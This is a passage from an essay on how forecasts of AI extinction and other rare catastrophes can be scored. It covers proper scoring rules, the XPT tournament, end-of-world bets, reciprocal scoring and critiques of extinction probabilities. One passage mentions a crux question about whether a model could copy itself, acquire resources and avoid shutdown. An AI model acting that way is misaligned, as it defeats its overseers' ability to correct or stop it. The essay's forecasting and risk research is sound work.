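| Questions needed | about 680 | about 390 |

The calculation for the Brier score goes as follows:

1. Extinction doesn't happen on 97% of the questions and does on 3%, so the expected gap is 0.97 × 0.000886 − 0.03 × 0.0515 = −0.000686.
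2. The two possible gaps are 0.0524 apart. The standard deviation is that distance times √(0.03 × 0.97), which gives 0.00894.
3. Over N questions, chance typically moves the average gap by 0.00894/√N, its standard error.
4. The expected gap is twice the standard error when √N = 2 × 0.00894/0.000686, or about 26. Squaring gives about 680 questions.

The same steps give about 390 questions for the log score. With that many, the superforecasters would come out ahead by luck only about 2% of the time. That is a demanding standard, but someone who was sure that one of the two figures was right could expect twenty-to-one evidence for the experts after about 83 questions.

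Since each group always gives the same figure, both scores depend only on how many of the events happen, so the log score's advantage doesn't come from using more information. The experts get the better Brier score if more than 1.69% of the events happen, the midpoint between 0.38% and 3%. They get the better log score if more than 1.27% happen, so the log score needs fewer questions to show that they are more accurate if the true rate is 3%. If the true rate were 0.38%, the Brier score would need fewer questions to identify the more accurate group, about 90 compared with 190 for the log score. These last two figures are rough, because fewer than one extinction would be expected in each set, and Serafini and colleagues warn that the bell-curve approximation behind such calculations is unreliable for rare events.

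No such set of questions exists, because it would need 680 separate humanities, each facing AI independently, with about twenty dying out. Repeating the question over time doesn't help, since 680 periods as long as the one from 2022 to 2100 would take 53,000 years and the first extinction would end the series. Questions about other rare events, such as bank failures or epidemics, could show whether a forecaster handles small probabilities well in general, but the same forecaster could still be wrong about AI. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) acknowledge in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that even skilled forecasters have a limited ability to anticipate rare or unprecedented events.

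Even seismologists, who can score a forecast on thousands of map squares, have this problem. Serafini and colleagues compared two forecasts over 10,000 squares, one giving each square a one in 1,000 chance of an earthquake and the other one in 3,000. They declared a winner only when a confidence interval for the difference in scores excluded zero. When the higher forecast was correct, it won 21% of trials under the Brier score and 30% under the log score. Nearly all the other trials were inconclusive. When the lower forecast was correct, it won only 15% of trials under either score. Real earthquakes also cluster, so 10,000 squares provide less information than 10,000 independent questions.

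### The forecaster's dilemma

People often judge forecasts only after a disaster. Serafini and colleagues used a probability of one in 1,000 in their examples because it is comparable to the estimated chance of a strong earthquake near L'Aquila, Italy, in the days before the 2009 earthquake that killed 309 people. In 2012 a court convicted six scientists and a government official of manslaughter in a case about the failure to warn the public. Italy's Supreme Court acquitted the scientists three years later. A forecast of one in 1,000 may have been right, but nobody could tell that from the earthquake alone.

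Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues (2015), in *Forecaster’s Dilemma*, show what happens when evaluators look only at the disasters that occurred: it pays to predict disaster every time. They simulated 10,000 values of a quantity that averages zero, with a third of its variance predictable and the rest pure chance. A "perfect" forecaster knew the predictable part. An "unconditional" forecaster knew only the long-run average and always said zero. An "extremist" knew as much as the perfect forecaster but always added 2.5. The average errors were:

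| Forecaster | All outcomes | Highest 5% of outcomes only |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect | **0.64** | 1.35 |
| Unconditional | 0.80 | 2.04 |
| Extremist | 2.51 | **1.16** |

The extremist is by far the worst forecaster overall but the best on the extreme cases. Most high outcomes occur when chance pushes the value above anything a good forecaster could have expected, and the extremist's bias happens to make up for that. When Lerch and colleagues made the quantity more predictable, the effect disappeared. The effect is therefore strongest in fields where forecasting is hard.

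The expected Brier score for a yes/no question is p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q², where p is the probability the forecaster believes and q is the probability they report. Lower scores are better. If evaluators ignore every question on which nothing happened, the second term disappears, and the forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting 100%, however small p is. Ignoring only some of those questions also distorts forecasts. If evaluators check every disaster but only one in a hundred non-disasters, someone who believes the risk is 1% gets the best expected score by reporting about 50%.

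Lerch and colleagues found the same problem in real forecasts of US economic growth from 1985 to 2011. A flexible statistical model did better than a simple one over the whole period, but worse when they scored only the quarters with very low growth. For inflation, scoring only the high quarters made all four of their models seem better at predicting a year ahead than at predicting the current quarter, which makes little sense.

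### Weighted scoring rules

According to Lerch and colleagues, arguably the only remedy is to score every case, including those where nothing happened. Weighted proper scoring rules do this while emphasising extremes. They apply to forecasts of a quantity, such as the number of deaths in an accident. Such a forecast implies a probability of exceeding each threshold, such as a thousand or a million deaths. The continuous ranked probability score, or CRPS, adds up the Brier scores for all the thresholds. A weighted version might count only thresholds above a million deaths.

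The evaluator chooses the threshold beforehand, and the weights depend on that threshold rather than on the outcome. Someone who exaggerates the chance of a million deaths therefore gets a worse score every time fewer people die. When the simulation used the ordinary CRPS to score only the highest 5% of outcomes, the extremist got 0.79 and the perfect forecaster got 0.96 (lower is better). The weighted rule scored all the outcomes but counted only thresholds in that top 5%. Under this rule, the perfect forecaster got 0.018, the unconditional forecaster, who had no information about individual cases, got 0.019, and the extremist got 0.575.

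Scoring several thresholds can also reveal errors that a single yes/no question misses. *Is Capability a Liability?* (2026) scored language models' forecasts in two ways. When the researchers turned each forecast into a yes/no probability and used the Brier score, more capable models tended to do better (a correlation of 0.50 between capability and performance). When they scored the full forecasts with the CRPS, more capable models tended to do worse at long horizons. The difference came from errors about how high the highest outcomes might go. Similarly, a Brier score for "Will an AI accident kill more than a thousand people?" would not show whether a forecaster had a sensible view of accidents that kill a billion.

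However, weighting cannot make up for missing data. Lerch and colleagues tested how often different rules could identify the better of two forecasts and found little benefit from weighting. When one of the forecasts is exactly right, the most powerful test compares how much probability each forecast gave to the data (the Neyman–Pearson lemma). The ordinary log score makes this comparison, and discarding part of it usually loses information.

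With few extreme events, weighted rules can favour the worse forecast. In one of these tests, high values were more common than under a normal distribution. One forecast was a normal distribution, and the other, better one partly allowed for the extra high values. With 100 observations, the weighted rules identified the better forecast less often as the threshold rose, and two of the three increasingly favoured the normal distribution. When no observation passes the threshold, the better score goes to whichever forecast gave less probability to passing it. For the same reason, someone who always says 0% leads until the first disaster.

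*Tail calibration of probabilistic forecasts* (2024) extends earlier proofs that proper scoring rules cannot reliably distinguish forecasts by how they treat the most extreme outcomes. For the same reason, *Distributional Regression with Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) cautions that two forecasts with similar expected scores may differ greatly in the probabilities they give to extreme outcomes.

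### Which rule suits catastrophic risk

The choice between the Brier and log scores depends on which decisions the forecasts are for. If a false alarm costs a city $1 million and a miss costs it $99 million, the city should act whenever the probability of disaster is above 1%. Merkle and Steyvers, in *Choosing a strictly proper scoring rule*, use the fact that any proper score for yes/no questions can be built as a weighted sum of the losses of many such decision-makers, each with a different threshold. The Brier score weights all thresholds equally, so those below 1% get only 1% of the total weight. The log score gives a threshold t a weight of 1/[t(1 − t)], which is about 25 times as much at 1% as at 50%.

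In Jewson's example, where the true chance is 10%, a forecast of 0% misleads people whose thresholds are below 10%, and a forecast of 25% misleads those whose thresholds are between 10% and 25%. If all thresholds matter equally, the 25% forecast does more harm, and the Brier score correctly ranks 0% as better. Weighting thresholds equally may be reasonable for rain. With extinction, a miss would do vastly more harm than most false alarms, so the decisions that matter have low thresholds, and the log score fits them better.

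Several other works support the log score for similar reasons. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) recommends it for distinguishing very low probabilities from extremely low ones. *Contrasting Probabilistic Scoring Rules* (2011) finds it good at exposing overconfident forecasts. Serafini and colleagues suggest that it may be the right choice for earthquake alarms, where overconfidence can lead to deaths, and that the Brier score may suit less dangerous cases.

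The main objection is that a single error can outweigh the rest of a forecaster's record. Someone who gives one chance in a million to an event that then happens gets a log score of 13.8, about the same as the total for answering twenty questions with 50%. Merkle and Steyvers compared ten people who had all forecast the same 21 world events. The rankings of these people under the Brier and log scores had a correlation of only 0.15. One person who often gave extreme probabilities came third under the Brier score but last under the log score, because a few of those forecasts were wrong. The exact correlation means little with so few people and questions, but the comparison shows that the choice of rule can greatly change the rankings.

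A heavy penalty for one miss is appropriate in principle when that miss could be a catastrophe, but only if people mean the tiny numbers they state, and often they may not. Alongside the 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed the public about human extinction. A commenter on the institute's announcement pointed out that the median estimate was 5% when the question asked for a percentage and one in 15 million when it asked for odds. The two versions also gave different examples, which may explain part of the gap. If the event happened, the log-score penalties would be 3.0 and 16.5, so the wording of the question could affect the score more than anything the respondents knew. An employee of the institute replied that the tournament's participants were probably less susceptible to this, but also that researchers have done very little work on forecasting low probabilities.

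Limiting forecasts to between 0.1% and 99.9%, as Metaculus does, makes 6.9 the worst possible log score on one question. The capped score gives no weight to people whose threshold for acting is below 0.1%, and it can't distinguish a forecast of one in a thousand from a forecast of one in a million. In 2022 the median superforecaster put the chance of AI-caused extinction by 2030 at one in a million, and under this cap would have had to report a figure a thousand times higher.

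The cap has to apply to the forecast, not just to the penalty. Suppose a site accepted forecasts of 0% but capped the penalty at 6.9. Someone who believed the risk was 0.2% would have an expected penalty of 0.0144 if they forecast 0.2% and 0.0138 if they forecast 0%. Anyone who thought the risk was below about 0.27% would minimize their expected penalty by forecasting 0%. If the site instead treats every forecast below 0.1% as 0.1%, the forecaster who believes 0.2% has no reason to report a different number.

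Evaluators can also report the largest errors separately. *Evolving with Open Worlds* (2026), which tests AI forecasters, gives the Brier score, the average log score, and the average log score on the worst 10% of questions. A reader can then see whether a poor average comes from many moderate errors or a few very large ones. If it comes from a single question, the reader can check whether the forecaster misjudged the risk or misread that question's resolution criteria.

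## Scoring predictions that resolve decades ahead or leave no one to keep score

A timeline that gives AGI an 85% chance of arriving by the end of 2035 also contains a probability for every earlier year, and a grader can score each of those when its year ends. Extinction forecasts are harder to score because no one would be left to score one that came true.

### Scoring a timeline year by year

Suppose two forecasters publish these invented probabilities that a milestone will have arrived by the end of each year:

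| Forecaster | 2027 | 2030 | 2035 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | 70% | 85% |
| B | 5% | 20% | 40% |

Each column is a yes/no question with its own Brier score. If nothing has happened by the end of 2027, the answer to the first question is "no". A scores 0.4² = 0.16 and B scores 0.05² = 0.0025, so B leads. If the milestone then arrives in 2029, the answer to both remaining questions is "yes". A's average over the three questions is (0.16 + 0.09 + 0.0225)/3 = 0.09, and B's is (0.0025 + 0.64 + 0.36)/3 = 0.33, so A wins overall. The possible final scores are:

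| Milestone arrives | A's average | B's average |
|---|---|---|
| By the end of 2027 | **0.16** | 0.63 |
| 2028–2030 | **0.09** | 0.33 |
| 2031–2035 | 0.22 | **0.13** |
| Later or never | 0.46 | **0.07** |

B's early lead is weak evidence that B's timeline is better, even though A's score of 0.16 is 64 times B's 0.0025. B gave a 95% chance that 2027 would end without the milestone, and A gave 60%. The ratio is about 1.6, so someone who had trusted the two equally would now think B's timeline 61% likely to be the better one. A critic would be wrong to declare A refuted in January 2028, because A also expected this result.

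The final averages can also mislead, because a single arrival in 2029 settles two of the three questions. A grader can avoid counting it twice by asking about each period only if the milestone hasn't arrived yet. After an uneventful 2027, A's timeline implies a 50% chance for 2028–2030 (30 of the remaining 60 points), and B's implies 16% (15 of the remaining 95). Under the log score, A's penalties for the two periods are 0.51 and 0.69, which add up to 1.20, exactly the score for the 30% that A originally gave to 2028–2030. B's add up to 1.90, the score for 15%. So A gave twice as much probability to what happened, which is one bit of evidence and a smaller lead than the averages of 0.09 and 0.33 suggest.

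The result also depends on which dates the grader asks about. If the milestone arrives in 2029 and the grader asked only about the ends of 2026, 2027 and 2028, the forecaster with the lower probabilities scores better on all three questions. Organisers therefore need to choose the dates in advance, along with criteria that will last. The funder Open Philanthropy, discussing old long-range forecasts, notes that a government may stop measuring a quantity reliably before a forecast about it falls due.

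### When nobody is left to keep score

For extinction, the "no" answers arrive on schedule, but nobody can record a "yes". This changes which forecast gets the best score.

As before, let p be the probability a forecaster believes and q the one they report, so that the expected Brier score is p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q². If the forecaster feels the penalty only when the catastrophe doesn't happen, the first term disappears, leaving (1 − p)q², which is smallest at q = 0. The forecaster would then do best to report 0%, whether they think extinction is 1% or 90% likely.

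Some catastrophes leave survivors. Let r be the probability that the forecaster still feels the penalty after a catastrophe. The expected penalty is then

> rp(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q²

Its slope with respect to q is −2rp(1 − q) + 2(1 − p)q. This is zero when (1 − p)q = rp(1 − q), which gives

> q = rp / (1 − p + rp)

For a belief of 10% and r = 0.5, the best report q is 0.05/0.95, or 5.3%. This is the same as multiplying the odds by r. A belief of 10% means odds of 1 to 9, and halving them gives 1 to 18. The log score and any other strictly proper rule lead to the same report, because the forecaster's expected penalties are proportional to those of someone who really believes q.

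| Belief | r = 1 | r = 0.5 | r = 0.1 | r = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 5.3% | 1.1% | 0% |
| 50% | 50% | 33% | 9.1% | 0% |
| 90% | 90% | 82% | 47% | 0% |

Reputation works in a similar way. A researcher who wrongly predicts extinction by 2030 will be criticized for it that year, while one who is right will get no credit. For extinction, r is zero. For a disaster that kills a tenth of humanity, it is higher, though survivors may not look up old forecasts. For the arrival of AGI without a disaster, it is close to 1. A person who cares about being proved wrong therefore has more reason to understate the chance of extinction than the chance of AGI, even when giving both forecasts in the same interview.

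This assumes that forecasters care only about their eventual score. Some may gain attention or donations from a frightening number now, which would instead encourage higher forecasts, and many people say what they believe. But even if everyone is honest, the public record will be lopsided, because anyone alive to read a list of past extinction forecasts will find only extinctions that didn't happen.

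### Bets that pay the pessimist in advance

Someone who bets that the world will end can't collect after winning, so the pessimist has to be paid in advance. Caplan (2017) published the terms of such a bet between the economist Bryan Caplan and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who fears that AI will destroy humanity. Caplan paid Yudkowsky $100 at once. Yudkowsky must pay back $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI outside human control has not ended the world before 1 January 2030. Caplan wins if biological humans are still living on the Earth's surface at that point.

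The odds are weak evidence of Yudkowsky's probability of doom, because his break-even point also depends on what he can earn on the $100 he holds for 13 years. If he earns nothing, he breaks even if he puts the chance of doom at 50%, since he then has an even chance of owing $200. If he can earn 2% a year above inflation, the money grows to $129, and he breaks even at a 35% chance of doom. At 5.5% it grows to $200, and he breaks even at zero. Caplan saw the bet mainly as a wager that real interest rates would stay below 5.5%. The economist Scott Sumner asked in a comment how it differed from any other loan.

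Yudkowsky made the bet partly because he wanted someone with Caplan's record to bet on human survival. He explained in the comments that Caplan had won all of his bets, while he himself had lost two bets of several thousand dollars in 2016. He warned readers that his bet with Caplan did not necessarily reflect a strong view about the probability.

A shorter bet is more informative because the money has less time to earn interest. In *Another End-of-the-World Bet*, Caplan (2026) describes paying Greg Colbourn $250 in return for $500, adjusted for inflation, if the world survives to the same date in 2030. If it does, Caplan doubles his money in under four years, a real return of at least 19% a year. Someone who can earn 2% a year should take Colbourn's side only if they put the chance of doom above roughly 46%. *I bet Greg Colbourn 10 k€ that AI will not kill us* describes a larger bet. The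 other bettor, who puts the annual risk of extinction at about one in ten million, staked €10,000 on humanity surviving to the end of 2027. Colbourn had told this bettor that AGI was zero to five years away and about 90% likely to lead to doom.

Caplan thinks people who took their belief in AI doom seriously would borrow massively to enjoy the final years, but says he has never met a believer who claimed to be doing so. His reasoning holds only for extreme pessimists. Someone who sees a 20% chance of doom within four years and borrows at 10% a year has an 80% chance of having to repay $1.46 for each dollar borrowed. The expected repayment is $1.17, so the loan is a bad deal.

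Paying in advance lets Yudkowsky use the money before the predicted extinction, but no one would be left to credit him for being right. Caplan would get that credit if humanity survives. The optimist also has to trust the pessimist to repay, and a pessimist who acts on his belief that the world will end may have spent the money. Stakes large enough to reveal much about someone's beliefs would require collateral, which would tie up the pessimist's assets and defeat the purpose of paying early.

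### Predicting what other forecasters will say

Another approach is to give forecasters their score before the catastrophe could happen, so that r no longer matters. *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) proposes a way to do this. Organisers recruit people with good forecasting records and divide them into two teams that can't communicate. Each person predicts the other team's median forecast, and closer predictions earn larger prizes. Everyone can have a score within days, even on a question about 2100.

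For this to produce good forecasts, the teams have to converge on the truth. Karger and colleagues give the example of three people, Anna, Bob and Charlie, who estimate how many people pandemics will kill in the next century. They can answer zero without thinking, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after serious modelling, and they win only if all three answers match. Agreeing on any of the three numbers is an equilibrium, because nobody gains by switching alone. But if Bob and Charlie know that Anna always does the modelling, and that anyone who does it will reach the same figure, 500 million is the only equilibrium.

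People could still cheat by contacting the other team, or ignore information they think the other team lacks. Karger and colleagues propose anonymous membership to prevent contact, and large teams to make it likely that someone on the other team has the same information. If each of 50 opponents has a 10% chance of finding an obscure article, the chance that all of them miss it is only 0.5%.

They tested the method on questions whose answers would soon be known. In June 2021, 1,284 people recruited online forecast ten quantities for the end of the month, including Covid cases and oil prices. One group could win money for accuracy and another for matching a panel of superforecasters, while a control group had no incentive to be accurate. On the main measure of error, where lower is better, the median was −0.53 for the accuracy group, −0.52 for the panel-matching group and −0.34 for the control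 group, so matching the panel worked about as well as aiming for accuracy directly. On a secondary measure, which used the whole range of each forecast, the panel-matching group did slightly worse than the accuracy group (−0.51 against −0.61).

A second study had no such check on most of its answers. In August 2020, two teams with strong records estimated how 13 policies would affect US deaths from Covid. The teams ranked the policies similarly, with a correlation of 0.83, but two independent teams can agree because they make the same mistake. Their combined median forecast for 2020 was 280,000 deaths, and the true figure was just under 379,000. Their forecast for 2021 was about 110,000 deaths, but the country passed 300,000 that year before the end of September. In an anonymous survey afterwards, seven of 19 participants admitted sometimes reporting something other than their true belief,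 though the difference averaged only 15%.

Extinction forecasts make these weaknesses worse. Someone who believes the risk is 10% but expects the other team's median to be 1% gets the best score by saying 1%. Karger and colleagues answer that people with strong records have little reason to expect bias from one another. That is reasonable for elections or oil prices, but nobody has a record of forecasting extinctions. Research also has to bring forecasters closer to the truth, because otherwise they can only converge on each other's opinions. And once an organiser has published medians, later forecasters can score well by repeating them.

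In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) accept part of this objection. They call such measures a "silver standard" and recommend treating them warily. They plan to pair every long-run question with a second question about the other team's median, and to trust scores on the second question only where they prove to reduce noise or bias, or to predict real outcomes.

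### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute tried this approach on a large scale in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), which ran from June to October 2022. According to *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, the 169 participants were 80 superforecasters and 89 experts. They first forecast alone, then discussed their forecasts in teams of only superforecasters or only experts. The organisers then merged each superforecaster team with an expert team, and after more debate everyone submitted individual forecasts again. Participants could earn bonuses for writing persuasive explanations and for accurately predicting other people's forecasts.

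At the end, the median expert gave a 6% chance that humanity would be extinct by 2100 from any cause, and the median superforecaster gave 1%. For a catastrophe that kills at least a tenth of humanity within a five-year period, the figures were 20% and 9%. In percentage points, the two groups disagreed most about AI and least about nuclear war. People who worried more about AI also tended to worry more about pandemics and nuclear war, which suggests that part of the disagreement is about how fragile the world is in general.

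Few participants changed their minds during four months of argument, even though they could earn money for persuading others. In comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement, some participants partly blamed the format. One recalled waiting more than a week for replies to comments, and had forgotten the details by then. Others pointed to who took part. About half of the experts dropped out, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters, and 42% of the experts had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, in which concern about extinction is common. The 6% median therefore comes from an unusual group of experts.

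The institute also found that the people who were best at predicting others' forecasts gave lower estimates of every risk. This is a reason to trust the lower estimates if skill at predicting others' forecasts is a sign of good judgement. But people who share the majority's outlook may find the majority easier to predict, and the tournament's results don't show which explanation is right.

Despite such doubts, other researchers already rely on the XPT forecasts. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) treats them as the "gold standard" for estimating future biological catastrophes, but acknowledges that they may be wrong.

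### Whether short-run skill carries over

The XPT also included short-run questions, partly so that researchers could later see whether the more accurate participants had been more or less worried about extinction. By mid-2025, 38 of its 172 questions had resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the results, *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk tournament*, reports that superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate. The best and worst groups were 0.18 standard deviations apart, a gap that could be due to chance.

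Both groups underestimated AI progress, superforecasters more so. The probabilities they had given to what happened were:

| Outcome | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH, a mathematics benchmark | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU, a test of general knowledge | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a reading test | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
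| **Average** | **24.6%** | **9.7%** |

On the Olympiad question, the experts gave 3.7 times as much probability to what happened. Multiplying the ratios for all four outcomes would favour the experts' forecasts by about 65 to one if the outcomes were independent. The actual evidence is much weaker, because anyone who expected slow progress in general would have missed all four.

The experts did worse than the superforecasters on climate technology. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 per kilogram in 2024, and the superforecasters expected $4.50; the actual price was $7.50. Both groups also greatly overestimated how much carbon dioxide machines would be capturing from the air, the experts by more. The two groups were equally accurate overall but made different errors in different fields, so the AI results are more relevant than the overall score to a reader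 interested in AI.

Individual forecasters in both groups failed to beat two simple rules, one predicting no change and one extending the current trend. Both rules have an advantage on questions about slow trends or unlikely events, as many of these were. The median of everyone's forecasts was better than a typical individual's by about one standard deviation, but did not beat the rule that extended the trend.

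The institute then compared each person's short-run accuracy with their estimates of long-run risk. The correlations were all close to zero, so accurate forecasters were no more or less likely than inaccurate ones to think extinction probable. This undermines the argument that superforecasters' low estimates deserve more trust because of their records, but it doesn't vindicate the experts' higher estimates. With only 38 questions, luck accounts for much of each person's accuracy score and could hide a modest relationship. More of the questions resolve in 2030, including whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed that AGI exists. The superforecasters gave that a 1% chance and the experts 9%.

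Evidence over longer periods is scarce. *Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024) examines forecasts that Philip Tetlock collected in 1988 and 1997, with horizons of 5, 10 and 25 years. The questions were whether particular countries would become declared nuclear powers and whether particular borders would change. Only 13 people took part in 1988 and 34 in 1997.

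Specialists in nuclear proliferation predicted it more accurately than the other participants did, with an average Brier score of 0.034 against 0.057. Specialists in border disputes had no such advantage on borders (0.097 against 0.092). Accuracy fell in both fields as predictions reached further ahead, but errors grew two and a half times as fast for borders. Long-range forecasting skill therefore exists in only some subjects, and finding that out required waiting 25 years. Tetlock and colleagues had also chosen questions about slow changes with known causes, which gave forecasters a chance of being right, and they describe the period as placid.

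The 1997 group also estimated the chance that someone would use a nuclear weapon in combat. Over 25 years, the proliferation specialists put it at 11% and the others at 18%. No one used one, so the specialists scored better. But over 100 years the two groups gave almost the same estimates, 40% and 42%, so knowing who was more accurate up to 2022 hardly changes the estimate for 2097. Tetlock and colleagues also calculate that if a nuclear war had broken out before 2007, the specialists would have had the worse Brier score, 0.85 against 0.73 for the others. A surprise disaster most hurts the scores of the people who were most confident it wouldn't happen, however accurate they had been until then.

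Scorers can immediately check whether the parts of a long-range forecast are consistent with each other. If a risk stays constant, someone who gives it 10% over five years should give it 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%, over 25 years. Most people in the study who started at 10% or more raised their forecasts for later dates too little. The proliferation specialists came closest to the correct pattern and were also more accurate. However, a forecaster can be perfectly consistent and still be far too high or too low throughout.

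### Near-term questions that would change minds

Researchers can look for early events that both sides agree would bear on the distant question, rather than ask who has been more accurate in general. Forecasters call a question about such an event a crux. In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute looked for cruxes in an adversarial collaboration, a joint project between people who disagree. The participants were 11 people worried about AI and 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters. The sceptics typically spent 80 hours on the project and the worried group 31.

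The question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. The worried group's median estimate fell from 25% to 20%, while the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. Some of this small convergence had little to do with the debate, since three of the six worried participants who lowered their estimates attributed the change to the attention AI risk had received from politicians and the public after the release of GPT-4.

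To measure a crux, the institute asked participants how likely a "yes" was and what they would believe after each answer. The average of those two later beliefs, weighted by the chance of each answer, must equal the current belief, because someone who expects to be less worried later should already be less worried now. In one of the institute's illustrations, a worried person at 25% considers a question with a 20% chance of "yes". A "yes" would lower the estimate to 6.2% and a "no" would raise it to 29.7%, giving a weighted average of 25%. A question is a good crux if its two possible answers would lead to very different beliefs and each has a real chance of occurring.

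The best shared crux was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI models, or a similar group would conclude by 2030 that a model could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. For the median pair of opponents, the answer would narrow the gap from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5 on average, or by about 5%. The effect is so small partly because the sceptics strongly expected a "no", which would barely change their estimate. In the interview *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, the institute's research director says that they gave a "yes" about a 1% chance, and that it would raise their estimate from 0.1% to 1%. A "no" would therefore lower it only to 0.09%.

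Many popular topics, such as AI's near-term economic effects, were weak cruxes. The groups mainly disagreed about timing. Both gave around a 90% chance that by 2100 AI would outperform people at more than 95% of economically relevant cognitive tasks. The sceptics gave a 30% chance, and the worried group 40%, to a broader set of disasters occurring within the next thousand years, including extinction, the loss of half the population and a severe fall in well-being. The worried group's median date for AI displacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, while the sceptics' was 2450. Scores collected before 2100 could therefore favour the sceptics for decades without testing the groups' shared view that the eventual danger is serious.

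The method also relies on people predicting their own reactions correctly. When 2030 comes, someone who promised to move from 0.1% to 1% may find a reason not to. Tetlock and colleagues suggest turning these promises into public "reputational bets", negotiated in advance, with a record of who honours them. Both sides would at least live to see these bets scored.

### Whether extinction probabilities should guide policy

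The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think the problem is more basic than scoring. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), they start from the principle that a state that restricts what people may do owes them a justification that doesn't depend on controversial beliefs they could reasonably reject. A probability of extinction can provide that justification only if there are good grounds for the number. They consider three kinds of grounds.

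One way to estimate a risk is from past frequency. Insurers can estimate the risk of a car crash from the records of similar drivers, but there is no comparable record for extinction caused by AI. People have suggested using the extinctions of animal species or the industrial revolution instead, but neither shows how likely anyone is to build superintelligent AI or lose control of it. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, titotal argues that deaths caused by AI are also a poor basis for extrapolation, because there have been too few to show a trend and any trend would describe current systems rather than the future ones people fear.

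A reliable theory can also support a forecast. Astronomers have never seen an asteroid wipe out a civilisation, but they can estimate the chance from the frequency of small impacts and the physics of large ones. AI risk depends on technical progress and politics, for which no such theory exists.

The remaining method is personal judgement, which Narayanan and Kapoor call "feelings dressed up as numbers". In the XPT, the middle half of the AI experts' estimates ranged from 0.25% to 12%, and three-quarters of the superforecasters estimated 1% or less. The forecasters' written explanations contained few quantitative models and included speculation that anyone might offer.

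Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a good track record can't stand in for an explanation, because it can't show whether a forecaster exaggerates tiny risks. They imagine one forecaster who knows every true probability and another who gives the same forecasts but never goes below 1%. If the two answer separate sets of ordinary questions, telling them apart takes about a hundred million forecasts under the log score and a trillion under the Brier score. These figures overstate the difficulty because most of the questions don't help distinguish the two, but even a better-chosen set would need far more questions resembling extinction by AI than anyone has.

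They also expect the forecasts to be too high, because people who think AI could transform the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting. Their argument about incentives is weaker. They say an uncertain forecaster should report the higher end of his or her range because the log score penalizes a miss so heavily, but they acknowledge in a footnote that the best report under a proper scoring rule is the mean of the range. And after an extinction nobody would be left to impose the penalty, so a forecaster who cared only about the score would report too low a number.

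Narayanan and Kapoor accept AI forecasts of benchmarks and economic effects, where forecasters' skill can be measured. For extinction, however, they want governments to choose policies that help across a range of risk estimates, including a negligible one, and to reject restrictions on AI development.

Hickman (2024) replied in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment* that probabilities for rare or unique events can still be useful to policymakers. Hickman worked for Metaculus and was one of the researchers behind the XPT. A summary posted beneath the piece gives two of the reasons: probabilities show who is consistently right about AI progress, and they complement scenarios and verbal predictions. The first reason depends on people who are good at predicting AI progress also being good at predicting extinction, and the XPT has so far found no sign that forecasters who were more accurate in the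 short run gave either higher or lower estimates of the risk.

Karger makes a more modest defence in the interview. He argues that people who testify about AI risk or write laws about it already assume that the risk is large enough to matter, or that it isn't, usually without saying how large. Published estimates let them say where they disagree, even if every estimate is wrong. Karger concedes that there is less evidence that forecasts of this kind are useful in practice than there is for, say, weather forecasts. His argument supports publishing the numbers, which Narayanan and Kapoor don't oppose, but not using them in a cost-benefit calculation.

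A reader raised a more serious difficulty in a comment under their essay. If nobody can estimate the risk, nobody can be confident in Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that restricting AI would make it worse. The reader also asked why, if good policies must be worthwhile even when the risk is negligible, they shouldn't also have to be worthwhile when it is high. Narayanan and Kapoor address part of this in another footnote by placing the burden of proof on whoever wants to restrict people's freedom. That is a view about how governments should treat their citizens, and someone who thinks a government's first duty is to keep them alive could place the burden on the developers instead.

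Some of the sceptics in the adversarial collaboration thought the exact number mattered less than either side supposed. One wrote that a 1% chance of 60% of humanity dying should lead to the same policy response as a 25% chance. A government that agreed would need to know only whether the risk was above some threshold, perhaps well below 1%. The median superforecaster's estimate of 0.38% might exceed that threshold, while an estimate of one in a million would not, and a government cannot use any existing track record to decide which of those to believe.

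## How published AI predictions have fared

Many published AI predictions are about things people can check within a year or two, such as benchmark scores, revenue and jobs. By late 2026, enough deadlines had passed to compare several groups of forecasters. Most underestimated how fast AI's abilities would improve. Those who expected little change in jobs and economic growth by then were right.

Few of these records use the Brier score. Some graders count hits and misses, others compare a median forecast with the result, and the AI Futures Project measures how fast events are moving compared with its scenario. Several of the best-known forecasters also grade their own predictions.

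### A survey and an expert panel

Sage's survey for the end of 2025 drew 421 people, mainly through X and the newsletter of its AI Digest website. They were unusually bullish and unusually worried. Half expected that by 2030 machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and three-quarters saw more than a 10% chance that such machines would lead to something as bad as human extinction. The research group Epoch AI analysed the answers together with AI Digest and the AI Futures Project:

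| Question | At the time of the survey | Median forecast for end of 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, machine learning problems (1 = human experts) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified, real software problems | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench, hacking competitions | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld, simple computer tasks | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
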